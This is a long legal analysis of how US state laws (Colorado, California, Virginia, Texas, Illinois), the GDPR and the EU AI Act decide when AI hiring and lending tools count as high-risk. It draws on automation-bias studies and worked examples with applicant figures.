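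The final test therefore depends on the reviewer and her procedure, not on how much the score affects her decision. A recruiter could understand the tool, read every file, have full authority and still choose the 20 people the tool ranked highest. The rules would not apply to her employer, whether she agreed with the tool on the merits or deferred to it without noticing.

### Colorado's path from "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

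Colorado's 2024 law defined a substantial factor as an AI output that assists in making a consequential decision and is "capable of altering the outcome". It expressly included any content, prediction or recommendation about a consumer that someone used as a basis for the decision. A score could therefore meet the definition even if it didn't change the outcome. But the law excluded some systems, such as those intended for a narrow procedural task.

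Businesses complained about the law's breadth, and legislators tried to narrow it the following year. One bill in the Colorado General Assembly would have applied specified requirements only to systems that make a consequential decision or are the "principal basis" for it. Another proposal would have cut the list of covered areas, but neither passed. A shorter list removes whole groups of people, such as tenants or borrowers, from the law's coverage, while a "principal basis" test keeps every group but excludes tools that people consult alongside other evidence. That test resembles the one in New York City's hiring law, which covers a score that outweighs every other criterion.

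Colorado lawmakers postponed the 2024 law from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis convened a working group to draft a replacement, according to DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*. The group's draft introduced the phrase "materially influence". Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework to Replace the Colorado AI Act* describes this as a higher bar than the 2024 test, because a system's output must affect the outcome, not merely be capable of altering it. The legislature adopted the phrase in May 2026.

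The final text of Colorado's 2026 law requires the system to be a "non-de minimis" factor in the decision and to affect the outcome. It excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses". If a recruiter glances at a tool's score and dismisses it as nonsense, the 2026 law should not cover the tool, though the 2024 law probably would have.

Technology companies still considered the test too broad. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), pointed out that California's threshold is much higher. CCIA (2026) asked for a presumption that the law does not cover general-purpose AI tools whenever a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the output. This would have been broader than California's exclusion, which also requires the human to understand the output and examine other information.

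### What counts as a trivial factor?

The 2026 law does not define "de minimis", and almost every dispute about a side-by-side review depends on what the term means. On 11 August 2026 the Colorado attorney general's office published draft rules and asked the public to choose between two definitions. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips thought the choice would decide whether some of the most common recruiting tools fell under the law (*Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*).

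Standard 1 gave "de minimis" its ordinary meaning. A factor would be de minimis only if its impact on the outcome was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", even if something else mattered more. Standard 2 treated any factor that was "not a substantial factor" as de minimis, which could include an output if other, independent information played a "significantly larger role".

The difference is clear when an employer combines scores. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* includes an example notice to a rejected candidate in which a tool's score has the same weight as each interviewer's. The example assumes that the tool materially influenced the decision. If there are three interviewers, the tool accounts for a quarter of the total. A quarter is more than trivial, so Standard 1 covers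 the tool. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the interviewers together played a significantly larger role.

Standard 1 fits the statute better. The legislature excluded "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses", but Standard 2 also excludes the wide range of factors between trivial and substantial. It brings back the word "substantial" from the 2024 law with nearly the opposite effect. The best defence of Standard 2 is that the legislature required an actual effect on the outcome and authorized the attorney general to clarify what that means, but it is still hard to see how "more than trivial" can mean "substantial".

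Both standards contained the same presumption. The Colorado Department of Law proposed to presume material influence when a score, rank, recommendation or similar output concerned the person in question, was consistent with the outcome, and either was reviewed by the decision-maker or screened the information she saw. The deployer could rebut the presumption with evidence, so it also affected how material influence would be proved.

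The standards differed in the evidence they accepted. Under Standard 1, an employer could show that the recruiter had recorded her own judgement before seeing the score, had never seen it, or had decided against it. The employer could also show that a documented and consistently applied criterion, such as a minimum grade average, had determined the outcome. Standard 2 focused on whether the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial other information, had reached an outcome consistent with it, and had enough authority and expertise to do so. These conditions closely resemble California's definition of human involvement. Under Standard 2, Colorado's much broader test would therefore be much closer to California's whenever an employer had good evidence of human review.

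Financial companies generally preferred Standard 2 but wanted more exceptions. The American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, asked the state to combine Standard 2's definition with Standard 1's rebuttal provisions and to count "credit score cutoffs" as independent factors (AFSA 2026). Its argument is reasonable for a rule that software merely applies faster than a clerk would, such as refusing anyone with a recent bankruptcy. A credit score is different because it is usually already a model's output. If a lender refuses everyone below 620, a human chose the cutoff, but a scoring model determined who falls below it. The lender in the SCHUFA case could also have described its practice as applying a cutoff chosen by a human.

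### The October draft, its critics and the final rules

On 6 October 2026 the attorney general's office released an interim draft that adopted Standard 2 and kept the presumption. According to Crenshaw's (2026) comments for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, the draft also accepted consistently applied hard cut-offs as grounds for rebutting the presumption, along with independent review and other evidence from the time of the decision.

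The Chamber welcomed Standard 2 but objected to the condition that the output be "consistent with the outcome", which it said confuses correlation with causation. It argued that the presumption "penalizes accuracy" because it applies even when a trained recruiter reaches the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds. The Chamber added that the statute requires the output to affect the decision, and that a match between the two does not show that it did.

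When most applicants are rejected, agreement between a tool's low scores and the rejections is very weak evidence that the scores influenced the decisions. Suppose a tool scores 200 applicants and a recruiter picks 20, and her choices are unrelated to the tool's top 20. On average, the two lists will share only 2 names, so she will reject 18 of the tool's top 20. But she rejects 180 people altogether, and the other 162 are also outside the tool's top 20. The score and the outcome therefore agree for 90% of rejected applicants, even though the score had no effect.

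The presumption may still be justified, because an applicant can't know what a recruiter was thinking, while the employer can at least show what the recruiter read and when. The consistency condition also helps employers a little, because it keeps the presumption from applying when a recruiter overrules the tool. The Chamber asked the state to remove the condition and make independent review, expertise and authority the deciding test. If the state removed the condition without adopting that test, the presumption would cover more decisions.

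Privacy groups had the opposite concern. In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed joint comments supporting rules that protect consumers (EPIC, 2026). By October, the three groups considered the draft a positive step but thought deployers could use some of its provisions to evade responsibility. EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, testified at the public hearing on 26 October that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. Standard 2 gives that concern some force, because an employer can describe its review procedure very favourably and an applicant has little means to check that description.

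Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, written for recruiters, that the attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November 2026. The rules keep the presumption, under which an output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a hiring decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. To rebut the presumption, the employer needs evidence of the other material the reviewer considered, the time available for each review and the reviewer's power to depart from the tool's output.

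Staney does not list agreement with the outcome among the conditions. If the attorney general dropped that condition, he answered the Chamber's logical objection, but businesses may not like the result, because the presumption would now apply even when a recruiter overrules the score. The time spent on review also matters. At three minutes each, 200 files take ten hours to read, and many employers buy a scoring tool to save those hours. An employer that claims a full side-by-side review but gave its recruiter one afternoon will have trouble rebutting the presumption.

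### The 200 applicants under each test

The table applies each test to the employer's three arrangements. It includes the failed "principal basis" bill and Standard 1 because they show thresholds Colorado could have set.

| Test | Cut-off, 180 files unread | Side-by-side review | Summaries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: "solely" | Covered, because no human considers the 180 | Outside, unless the recruiter merely follows the score | Outside, because the recruiter decides |
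| California: "substantially replace" | Covered for the 180 | Outside if the recruiter meets all three conditions | Probably outside |
| Colorado 2025 bill: "principal basis" (failed) | Covered | Outside unless the score mattered most | Outside |
| Colorado 2026: "materially influence", Standard 2 | Covered | Presumed covered, but the employer can show independent review | Outside if the summary contains no influential inference |
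| Colorado 2026: "materially influence", Standard 1 (not chosen) | Covered | Covered unless the score's effect was trivial | Outside if the summary contains no influential inference |
| Colorado 2024: "substantial factor" (repealed) | Covered | Covered, because the score could have changed the outcome | Probably covered, because the summary is a basis for the decision |

All the tests cover the cut-off. The employer might argue that "interview the top 20" is a hard cut-off of the kind that Colorado's October draft accepted, but the limit depends on the tool's ranking. The argument would be much stronger if the software removed only applicants without a legally required nursing licence.

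SIFMA (2026), a securities industry trade group, proposed another exception, asking Colorado to recognise that "automated out-sorting for human review" does not materially influence a decision. This is sensible if the software sends difficult cases to a person who considers them from the beginning. It would not cover an employer that never reads the 180 files, because those applicants get no human review.

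The tests differ most on the side-by-side review. California excludes the tool if the recruiter is qualified and does her job, while Colorado presumes the tool is covered unless the employer shows that she did. The two states may reach the same result in most cases for a careful employer, but Colorado's approach is harder on a careless one, which will probably have kept no evidence. Under Colorado's 2024 law, the quality of her review would not have affected whether the tool was covered.

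Whether the law covers a tool that summarises applications depends on what the tool writes. In August the Colorado Department of Law proposed to define an inference as "any opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion". A summary that mentions "seven years as a ward nurse" repeats a fact from the file, but "limited leadership potential" is a judgement about the applicant and fits that definition. To stay outside the law, an employer would have to stop the tool from making such judgements, which is difficult because summarising with a language model involves selecting what to mention and how to describe it. The August draft also repeated the statute's separate exclusion for summarising tools, but did not explain "administrative processing".

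If the recruiter reads only the summaries, she analyses only the tool's output, so on a literal reading of California's rules she fails the second condition for human involvement. Yet it would be odd to conclude that the tool had substantially replaced her, since its output did not indicate whom to invite. The safest course is to give her the original files and make sure that she opens them.

### Automation bias

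Whether human review should take a tool out of scope depends partly on how people respond to the tool's output. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence points against it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions this bias by name and requires providers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can stay aware of it.

In the most relevant experiment, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations with recommendations from a simulated AI system. The researchers controlled the quality of the résumés and varied the race that names and group memberships suggested. Participants who worked without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, selected candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured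 it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the biased recommendations even though they thought them poor or unimportant.

Much like the recruiter in a side-by-side review, these participants had the résumés in front of them and were free to disagree. The experiment shows that access to the file and authority to decide don't guarantee independent judgement. It doesn't measure how often real recruiters defer to their software, because the participants were not professional recruiters with a real vacancy to fill and the 90% figure comes from the conditions with the strongest effect.

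Expertise and training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. All of them received a chatbot's advice on six cases, but for one group the advice contained deliberate errors in three. That group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, and the other scored about 85%. The study was small and concerned medicine, but the doctors had the expertise and authority that matter under California's test and Colorado's Standard 2.

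People can review a tool's recommendations less carefully when the tool is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters algorithmic recommendations of different quality. Recruiters with the higher-quality algorithm put in less effort and assessed applicants less accurately than those with a poorer one. If this holds more widely, human review will become a weaker reason to exclude hiring software from these legal definitions as the software improves.

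Some experiments found no automation bias. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three studies in the Netherlands in which participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. The third study used civil servants and took place soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that had wrongly flagged parents for benefits fraud, which may have made them suspicious of algorithms. These results are compatible with the hiring experiment, because a score can strongly influence people even if they trust it no more than a colleague. If a law covers systems based on how much they contribute to a decision, the amount of influence matters more than whether it exceeds a colleague's.

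The main argument for letting human review take a tool out of a law's scope is that employers would otherwise have less reason to pay for that review. An employer would have the same duties whether or not a recruiter spent ten hours reading the files. Crenshaw argued that Colorado's presumption weakens the incentive in this way. A law without such an exclusion would also cover much ordinary software, because people now consult AI about almost everything. Applicants who receive the same notice from every employer will probably stop reading it.

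The experiments still give good reason to doubt a complete exclusion. Under California's rules, a qualified recruiter's review removes the employer's duty to notify the applicant as well as the heavier duties, even though the recruiter may have picked up the tool's biases without knowing it. Notice costs an employer little, and it matters most to an applicant who would otherwise not know that software had scored her. It would make more sense for good human review to reduce the expensive duties but keep the notice.

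Colorado has a more demanding standard for review, but applies it to the review that a rejected applicant can request. It requires that reviewer to have training, consider the primary evidence and "not default to the system output". California's test for full exemption from its rules has no such condition against deferring to the system.

The order in which a recruiter sees the information may matter more than her qualifications. *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (Agudo et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which participants judged whether defendants were guilty with the help of an algorithm that was sometimes wrong. The algorithm's errors reduced their accuracy more when they saw its output before making their own judgement. This supports using the kind of evidence that Colorado's Standard 1 suggested, which is a judgement the recruiter records before she sees the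 score.

An employer could also test how the scores affect the recruiter's choices by hiding them for a random sample of applicants and comparing the choices made with and without them. With 200 applicants the results would be noisy, but a large employer could pool several rounds of hiring. This test would address the Chamber's complaint about correlation and causation better than any description of the recruiter's authority. But it would measure only an average effect, so it could not prove that the score made no difference to a particular applicant.

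## What harm the law has in view: discrimination, adverse outcomes and intent

Two state laws can cover the same hiring tool but address different harms. One may require the employer to guard against discrimination, while another requires it only to explain each rejection. The harm a law addresses determines what the employer must do before using the tool, and whether anyone must check how the tool treats groups such as women or older applicants.

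### Colorado's 2024 Act and "algorithmic discrimination"

Colorado's first AI Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), was about "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as any condition in which the use of an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic, such as age, disability, race, religion, sex or limited proficiency in English. Differential treatment means treating someone worse because of the characteristic, as when software deducts points from applicants over fifty. Differential impact, which lawyers usually call disparate impact, means that a practice which looks neutral has worse results for one group. It does not require an intention to harm anyone.

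The "substantial factor" test decided which systems the Act covered, whether or not they discriminated. The definition of algorithmic discrimination determined what companies had to do about those systems. Developers and deployers had to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination.

Reasonable care is a standard, but the Act gave companies a more definite way to meet it. If a company did everything else the Act required, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care, and the attorney general would have to prove otherwise. An employer with a ranking tool would have had to:

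- run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology
- complete an impact assessment every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification
- review each year whether the tool was causing discrimination
- notify applicants, and give rejected ones the principal reasons, a chance to correct their data and an appeal
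- tell the attorney general within 90 days if it discovered that the tool had discriminated, a duty that appears in the legislature's own summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024)

The impact assessment had to describe the tool's purpose, its inputs and outputs, its known limitations and the employer's monitoring. Most importantly, it had to analyze whether the tool posed a foreseeable risk of discrimination and what the employer had done about that risk. The Act did not explicitly require the employer to compare selection rates between groups, but a serious analysis would probably have to include that comparison.

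The word "unlawful" made the duty harder to apply. The Act did not say which unequal results were unlawful, so an employer had, in effect, to predict how a court would rule under other discrimination laws, where the answer often depends on whether the practice is justified. This uncertainty was less harsh because the employer owed only a duty of care, which it would not breach if it took reasonable precautions, even if its tool turned out to discriminate. But an employer that took no precautions could breach the duty before any applicant was harmed.

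### Virginia's version and the veto

In February 2025 Virginia's legislature passed a bill on the same model. The text a Senate committee proposed that month, Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025), defined algorithmic discrimination almost identically but added sexual orientation. It also included a duty of care, risk management programmes and impact assessments.

The Virginia bill covered fewer systems. An AI output counted as a substantial factor only if it was the "principal basis" for the decision, which the bill defined as using the output without human review or without meaningful human consideration. This definition is much closer to California's test than to the ordinary meaning of the words.

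The bill arguably did not protect job applicants from hiring tools, even though it listed "access to employment" among its consequential decisions. A decision counted only if it affected a "consumer", and the bill's definition of that term excluded a person "acting in a commercial or employment context", which arguably describes someone applying for a job. A court might have rejected this reading because it makes the employment entry almost pointless, but an employer could have argued for it.

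The bill would have taken effect in July 2026 and was friendlier to industry than Colorado's law, according to Faegre Drinker's *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025). Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March 2025. In his *Governor's Veto*, he called the framework "burdensome" and pointed to a 2024 executive order that had already set safeguards for AI in the state's executive branch. The bill would have cost AI developers nearly $30 million, according to National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025). *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* reports that Youngkin also thought a rigid framework was unsuited to a fast-moving industry and especially hard on small firms that "lack large legal compliance departments".

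The executive order does little to support the veto, because it governs state agencies and the bill excluded government bodies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), which urged Youngkin to veto the bill, made the better argument that legislators should rely on existing laws and add new ones only where those fail. Discrimination law already prohibits discriminatory hiring, whatever tool the employer uses. But it mostly applies after the harm has occurred, and it does not generally require employers to assess a tool before using it. That requirement was the main thing the bill would have added.

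Delegate Michelle Maldonado, who sponsored the bill, replied that it would have ensured that nobody could use AI to discriminate in housing, health care, education and other fields. This overstates the bill, which required reasonable care but did not guarantee a result. The House of Delegates sustained the veto on 2 April (FastDemocracy, 2025).

### Why Colorado replaced its law

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had similar doubts about his state's Act but signed it. In a May 2024 letter, he asked legislators to "significantly improve" the Act before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. His main complaint was the "complex compliance regime" it created for developers and deployers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) recounts.

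Industry kept up its pressure after legislators postponed the Act in 2025, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. The replacement, SB 26-189, passed both chambers by large majorities, and Polis signed it on 14 May 2026.

The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. It also removes legal services from the covered fields and no longer uses the term "algorithmic discrimination".

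### What counts as an "adverse outcome"

SB 26-189 replaces discrimination with the "adverse outcome", which triggers most of a consumer's rights. The first part of the definition covers a decision that denies, ends or materially reduces a person's access to an opportunity or service, such as an employer rejecting a job applicant or the state cutting off a family's benefits. Such a decision is an adverse outcome even if the tool treats all groups equally. If the tool materially influenced the applicant's rejection, the employer owes the applicant an explanation.

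The second part covers worse prices, pay or other terms if they meet two conditions. The terms must be materially less favourable than those offered to "similarly situated consumers", and they must be reasonably likely to limit, delay, effectively deny or fundamentally alter the person's access. Davis Wright Tremaine take this to mean that both worse terms and outright rejections trigger the duties. That is right, but the second condition excludes many cases of worse terms.

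Suppose two similar borrowers each want $20,000 over five years to buy a car. A lender's software sets the rate at 7% for one and 9% for the other, so they would pay about $396 and $415 a month. The extra $19 a month probably won't keep the second borrower from taking the loan, so she may have no right to an explanation. At 25% she would pay about $587 a month, which might keep her from taking the loan.

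The comparison with similar consumers is also a weak test. A borrower rarely knows what the lender offered other people, so in practice the lender decides whether it owes her a notice. The law does not say which characteristics make people similar. If the lender compares only people with the same score, and the score sets the price, the comparison will never show that anyone received worse terms. The comparison will be useful only if similarity is based on facts about the borrower, such as her income and debts, and not on the tool's output.

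### What a rejected applicant receives

Under SB 26-189, the employer must first give notice before it uses the tool, and a prominent link near the application form is enough. After a rejection, the employer must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also tell the applicant how to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and the categories and sources of the personal data used.

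The 2024 Act required disclosure of the "principal reason or reasons" for the decision, but the 2026 statute omits these words. "Software ranked your application, and a recruiter relied on the ranking" might satisfy the statute, but it would not help the applicant much, because she would not learn why she was rejected, such as for having less than two years' experience. Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) would restore the requirement to give the principal reasons.

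The right to correction covers facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant can have a database corrected if it attributes someone else's criminal conviction to her, but she cannot demand a different prediction if the tool predicts that she will leave within a year. She can, however, ask for a human review. The 2024 Act required such a review wherever it was technically feasible, which is nearly always the case. The new "commercially reasonable" limit lets an employer with 10,000 rejected applicants argue that reviews would cost too much.

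SB 26-189 leaves discrimination to older laws, chiefly the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, but changes who is liable. If a tool contributes to unlawful discrimination, a court must divide the fault between developer and deployer. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. Contract terms that shift the cost of one party's own discrimination to the other are generally void, so a vendor that sells a biased ranking tool for hiring generally can't use its standard terms to make the employer pay the vendor's share. Complying with the notice duties is not a defence to a discrimination claim.

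### Texas and the intent to discriminate

The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (*H.B. No. 149*) has no high-risk category. Instead, it prohibits certain purposes, regardless of the type of system. Nobody may develop or deploy AI in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or with the sole intent of infringing constitutional rights. The Act's ban on social scoring applies only to government bodies.

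The provision relevant to a hiring tool prohibits developing or deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". A disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to show that intent. The Act's definition of "consumer" excludes people in an employment context, as Virginia's did, but the exclusion does not affect this provision, which protects classes of people and does not use the word "consumer".

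A private employer in Texas has no duty under the Act to assess its tool, notify applicants or explain rejections. *Texas Joins the Fray and Enacts AI Legislation* (Ackie, Flores and colleagues, 2025) observes that most of the burden falls on government. State agencies, for example, must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Moore & Van Allen's *A Red State Model for Comprehensive AI Laws* notes that Texas, unlike Colorado and the EU, does not tie its duties to decisions about jobs, housing, loans or health care.

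The bill that Texas legislators first considered, in December 2024, would have imposed duties on developers, distributors and deployers to prevent algorithmic discrimination and required impact assessments for high-risk systems, according to *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI laws. The enacted text may retain a trace of that approach. It presumes that a defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", though nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care.

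The intent provision changes little for employers, because Texas law already prohibited intentional discrimination, as Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas* points out. It does extend the prohibition to developers, who often are not the employer. According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, witnesses warned legislators that unchecked AI systems may "inadvertently" perpetuate bias, but the provision does not cover unintentional bias.

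### Illinois and discriminatory effect

Illinois made the opposite choice for employment. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804* (HB 3773) amended the state's Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026. An employer violates civil rights if it uses AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" in recruitment, hiring, promotion, dismissal or other terms of employment. Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. Where people live often correlates with their race, so software can sort applicants by race even without data on it.

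This provision also has no high-risk category and no threshold for how much the AI must contribute to a decision. SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act* reproduces a comment by the law firm Mayer Brown, which notes that the provision's definition of AI is broad and lacks the exemptions in Colorado's 2024 Act. The provision covers any employer with at least one employee in Illinois for twenty weeks of the year, so a bakery that uses a chatbot to choose counter staff has the same duty as a large bank.

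The provision protects "employees", and the Human Rights Act's definition of that word mentions people who perform services and applicants for apprenticeships, but not ordinary job applicants. Courts will probably still read the provision to include job applicants, because it expressly applies to recruitment and hiring.

Illinois law specifies the result employers must avoid but not how to avoid it, and it does not require an audit or an impact assessment. Employers must give notice that they are using AI, and the statute leaves the details to the Illinois Department of Human Rights. The department temporarily withdrew its proposed rules in June 2026, according to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026), but the duty to give notice stayed in force.

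### One set of figures under five laws

Suppose a ranking tool rewards an unbroken employment history. An employer uses it to help screen applications from 100 men and 100 women, and selects 60 of the men and 36 of the women for interviews. Many of the women lost points for years they spent raising children, though nobody at the employer or the vendor intended this.

The usual first step in measuring disparate impact is to divide one group's selection rate by the other's. Here the rates are 36% and 60%, and the ratio is 0.6. Guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. To reach 0.8, the employer would have had to select 48 women, 12 more than it did.

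A ratio below 0.8 does not prove that the employer broke the law. The gap might be due to chance. If an employer selects six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, but the difference is only two people. With 100 applicants in each group, a gap of 24 percentage points is more than three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Even if the gap is not due to chance, federal employment law allows the employer to defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. This employer would need evidence that people with career breaks do the job worse. The applicants can still win if they identify an alternative that serves the employer as well and harms women less.

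The table applies the five laws to these facts, on the assumption that the tool contributed enough to the decisions to be in scope.

| Law | What the employer must answer for | Result on these figures |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado 2024 (repealed) | Whether it took reasonable care against discrimination | The employer would have had to investigate, and would be liable if it had been careless |
| Virginia 2025 (vetoed) | The same, if job applicants count as consumers | Much the same as Colorado 2024 |
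| Colorado 2026 | Whether it notified applicants and explained rejections | All 104 rejected applicants have the same rights, and the ratio is irrelevant |
| Texas | Whether it intended to discriminate | No violation on the figures alone |
| Illinois | Whether the tool had a discriminatory effect | Probable violation, unless the employer can justify the practice |

The Illinois result is not certain, because the new provision does not mention business necessity. An employer would argue that this usual defence still applies because the provision uses the term "discrimination". That seems the better reading, since otherwise any test on which two groups perform differently could be illegal, but a court has to decide.

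Under Colorado's 2026 law, the employer sends explanations to 40 men and 64 women. Each letter concerns one application, so it is a good way to find an error in that person's file, but a woman who learns that her accurately recorded career break counted against her doesn't learn that the same thing happened to many others. She may suspect it and sue under the Anti-Discrimination Act, but she would need the employer's records to calculate the ratio. The 2024 Act's annual review gave the employer a reason to look for the pattern itself.

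The Texas case is harder if the employer calculates the ratio and keeps using the tool. The Act does not define intent. In a 1979 constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, the US Supreme Court held that a legislature does not intend to discriminate against women merely because it knows a policy will disadvantage them. It must adopt the policy at least partly because of that disadvantage. If Texas courts follow this approach, the employer would still not be liable. An email praising the tool for screening out mothers would change that result, and the ratio could then serve as supporting evidence.

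### Intent or effect

The best argument for an intent test is that a company can comply without a statistician. An employer knows its own purposes, so it doesn't need to record the race or sex of its applicants or worry that next month's applicants will produce a different ratio. This matters most to the small firms that Youngkin had in mind. An intent test also limits liability to conduct that almost everyone considers wrong.

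But biased results from software rarely require biased intent. A hiring tool trained on past decisions can learn to favour applicants without career breaks, which puts women at a disadvantage even if nobody chose to penalise them. Most harm from hiring software probably arises this way. If so, Texas has prohibited the less common kind, intentional discrimination, and left the rest to older laws. Those laws have become less dependable at the federal level, where an April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

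An effects test covers unintended harm and gives employers a reason to find it, but it also creates uncertainty about whether a tool is lawful. The same tool might have an impact ratio of 0.9 at one company and 0.6 at another because different people apply, so a vendor can't promise that its product is lawful everywhere. An employer that checks every job for differences by sex, race and age will also find some ratios below 0.8 by chance. It can't fix a low ratio by adding points to women's scores, because federal law prohibits adjusting test scores by sex or race. It has to change what the tool measures or buy another one.

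An effects test can discourage testing, since an employer that finds its tool selects one group at 0.6 times the rate of another has created evidence against itself. Colorado's 2024 Act dealt with this by excluding self-testing from its definition of discrimination. It also gave a defence to companies that followed a recognised risk framework and took specified steps to find and correct violations. Texas protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through testing, though testing is less likely to reveal a violation there because the law requires intent. Employers most need such protection under the Illinois provision, which contains none.

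An effects test with a defence for employers that test their tools and fix the problems they find would answer most of the objections on both sides. Colorado's 2024 Act came fairly close to this, but its less useful requirements for programmes, statements and reports made it easy to attack as paperwork. The effects test needs only four numbers for each pair of groups, but employers have to know their applicants' sex, race or age to get those numbers, and many would have to start asking.

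## Who decides whether a system is high-risk

Most AI laws let the company that would have to comply decide first whether its system is covered. In California, an employer judges whether its recruiters are involved enough in hiring to exempt a tool from the rules. In Colorado, the employer judges whether a score materially influenced a rejection. Neither state approves these judgements in advance or keeps a public register of the tools that companies consider exempt.

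Legislators have practical reasons to let companies classify their own systems. A company knows what its product does, and no authority could examine every piece of software before sale. But the company saves money if it concludes that the law does not apply. The EU AI Act addresses this conflict of interest in more detail than most laws. The provider classifies its own system, and national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, supervise the classification.

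### The EU procedure

The exception in Article 6(3) is available only for the listed uses in Annex III. A safety component in a lift or a medical device cannot use it, however small its role. For a system whose intended purpose is on the list, the procedure has five steps:

1. The provider checks whether the system profiles individuals. If it does, the system is high-risk and the exception is unavailable.
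2. The provider checks whether the system meets at least one of four conditions, such as performing only a "narrow procedural task".
3. If so, it documents its assessment before the system goes on the market.
4. It registers the system in a public EU database.
5. An authority may ask for the assessment, evaluate the system and reclassify it.

The role of risk in the second step is less clear. Article 6(3) first exempts a system that "does not pose a significant risk of harm", including by not materially influencing a decision. It then applies this exemption where any of the four conditions is met. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission treats the conditions as the whole test, so a system that meets one of them is exempt even if some risk remains, and the provider does not assess risk separately. However, the Commission also wants the conditions read narrowly and in light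 of the words about materially influencing a decision, so a provider still has to consider the system's effects.

Gasiola and colleagues instead read the provision as requiring the provider to assess the concrete risk of its system. In their view, the four conditions only indicate that the risk is low. They warn that this invites "risk hacking", in which a provider chooses the method of calculating risk that gives the lowest result.

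Suppose a tool wrongly rejects one applicant in 10,000 because of a software fault. The provider could report a risk of 0.01% per applicant, which sounds negligible. But if 50,000 people apply through the tool each year, the chance of at least one wrongful rejection that year is more than 99%, and the average is five. The provider could also keep few records and check only 100 applications, in which case it would probably find no errors and might report a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. Their paper is an argument about incentives and does not measure how often providers do this.

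If the Commission's reading is correct, this kind of manipulation matters less, because the provider wouldn't have to calculate a probability to claim the exception. The provider would instead have a reason to describe the system's task as narrowly as possible. But an authority can check a task description more easily than an estimate of harm, which is a good argument for the Commission's reading.

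### The four conditions

The narrow procedural task condition covers software that changes the format of data or sorts it into fixed categories. The European Commission gives the example of a system that sorts school applications by the grade applied for. Another example is a tool that checks a lawyer's bar membership number against the official register and reports only "confirmed" or "not confirmed". A tool that labels documents as "useful" or "less useful" does not qualify, because the labels influence which documents the human reader takes seriously.

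A system may also qualify for the exemption if it only refines the result of work that a person has already completed. The Commission's examples include software that flags contradictions in a finished document. A system does not qualify if it proposes a substantially different decision or if its improvement changes anyone's rights or economic position.

That limit is hard to apply. If the software flags an error in a decision to refuse benefits and the official then grants them, the claimant's position has changed. The provider can argue that the official made the change, but elsewhere the Commission does not accept that a system should be exempt because a human makes the final decision. It is probably better to distinguish software that only identifies a problem from software that suggests the answer.

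The next condition covers software that detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them. The Act's preamble mentions a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. In the Commission's hiring example, an employer uses anonymised CV scores, interview notes and hiring outcomes to check its past decisions for bias. A law against discriminatory effects should encourage this kind of testing, so it makes sense to exempt it from the heavy duties.

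This condition gives the software a larger role than the other conditions do, because its findings may lead a person to change a completed assessment. But the condition requires "proper human review", meaning the reviewer considers the software's findings together with everything that mattered in the original assessment. The software may point out that a decision differs from earlier ones, but it may not work out criteria from those earlier decisions and propose a new result.

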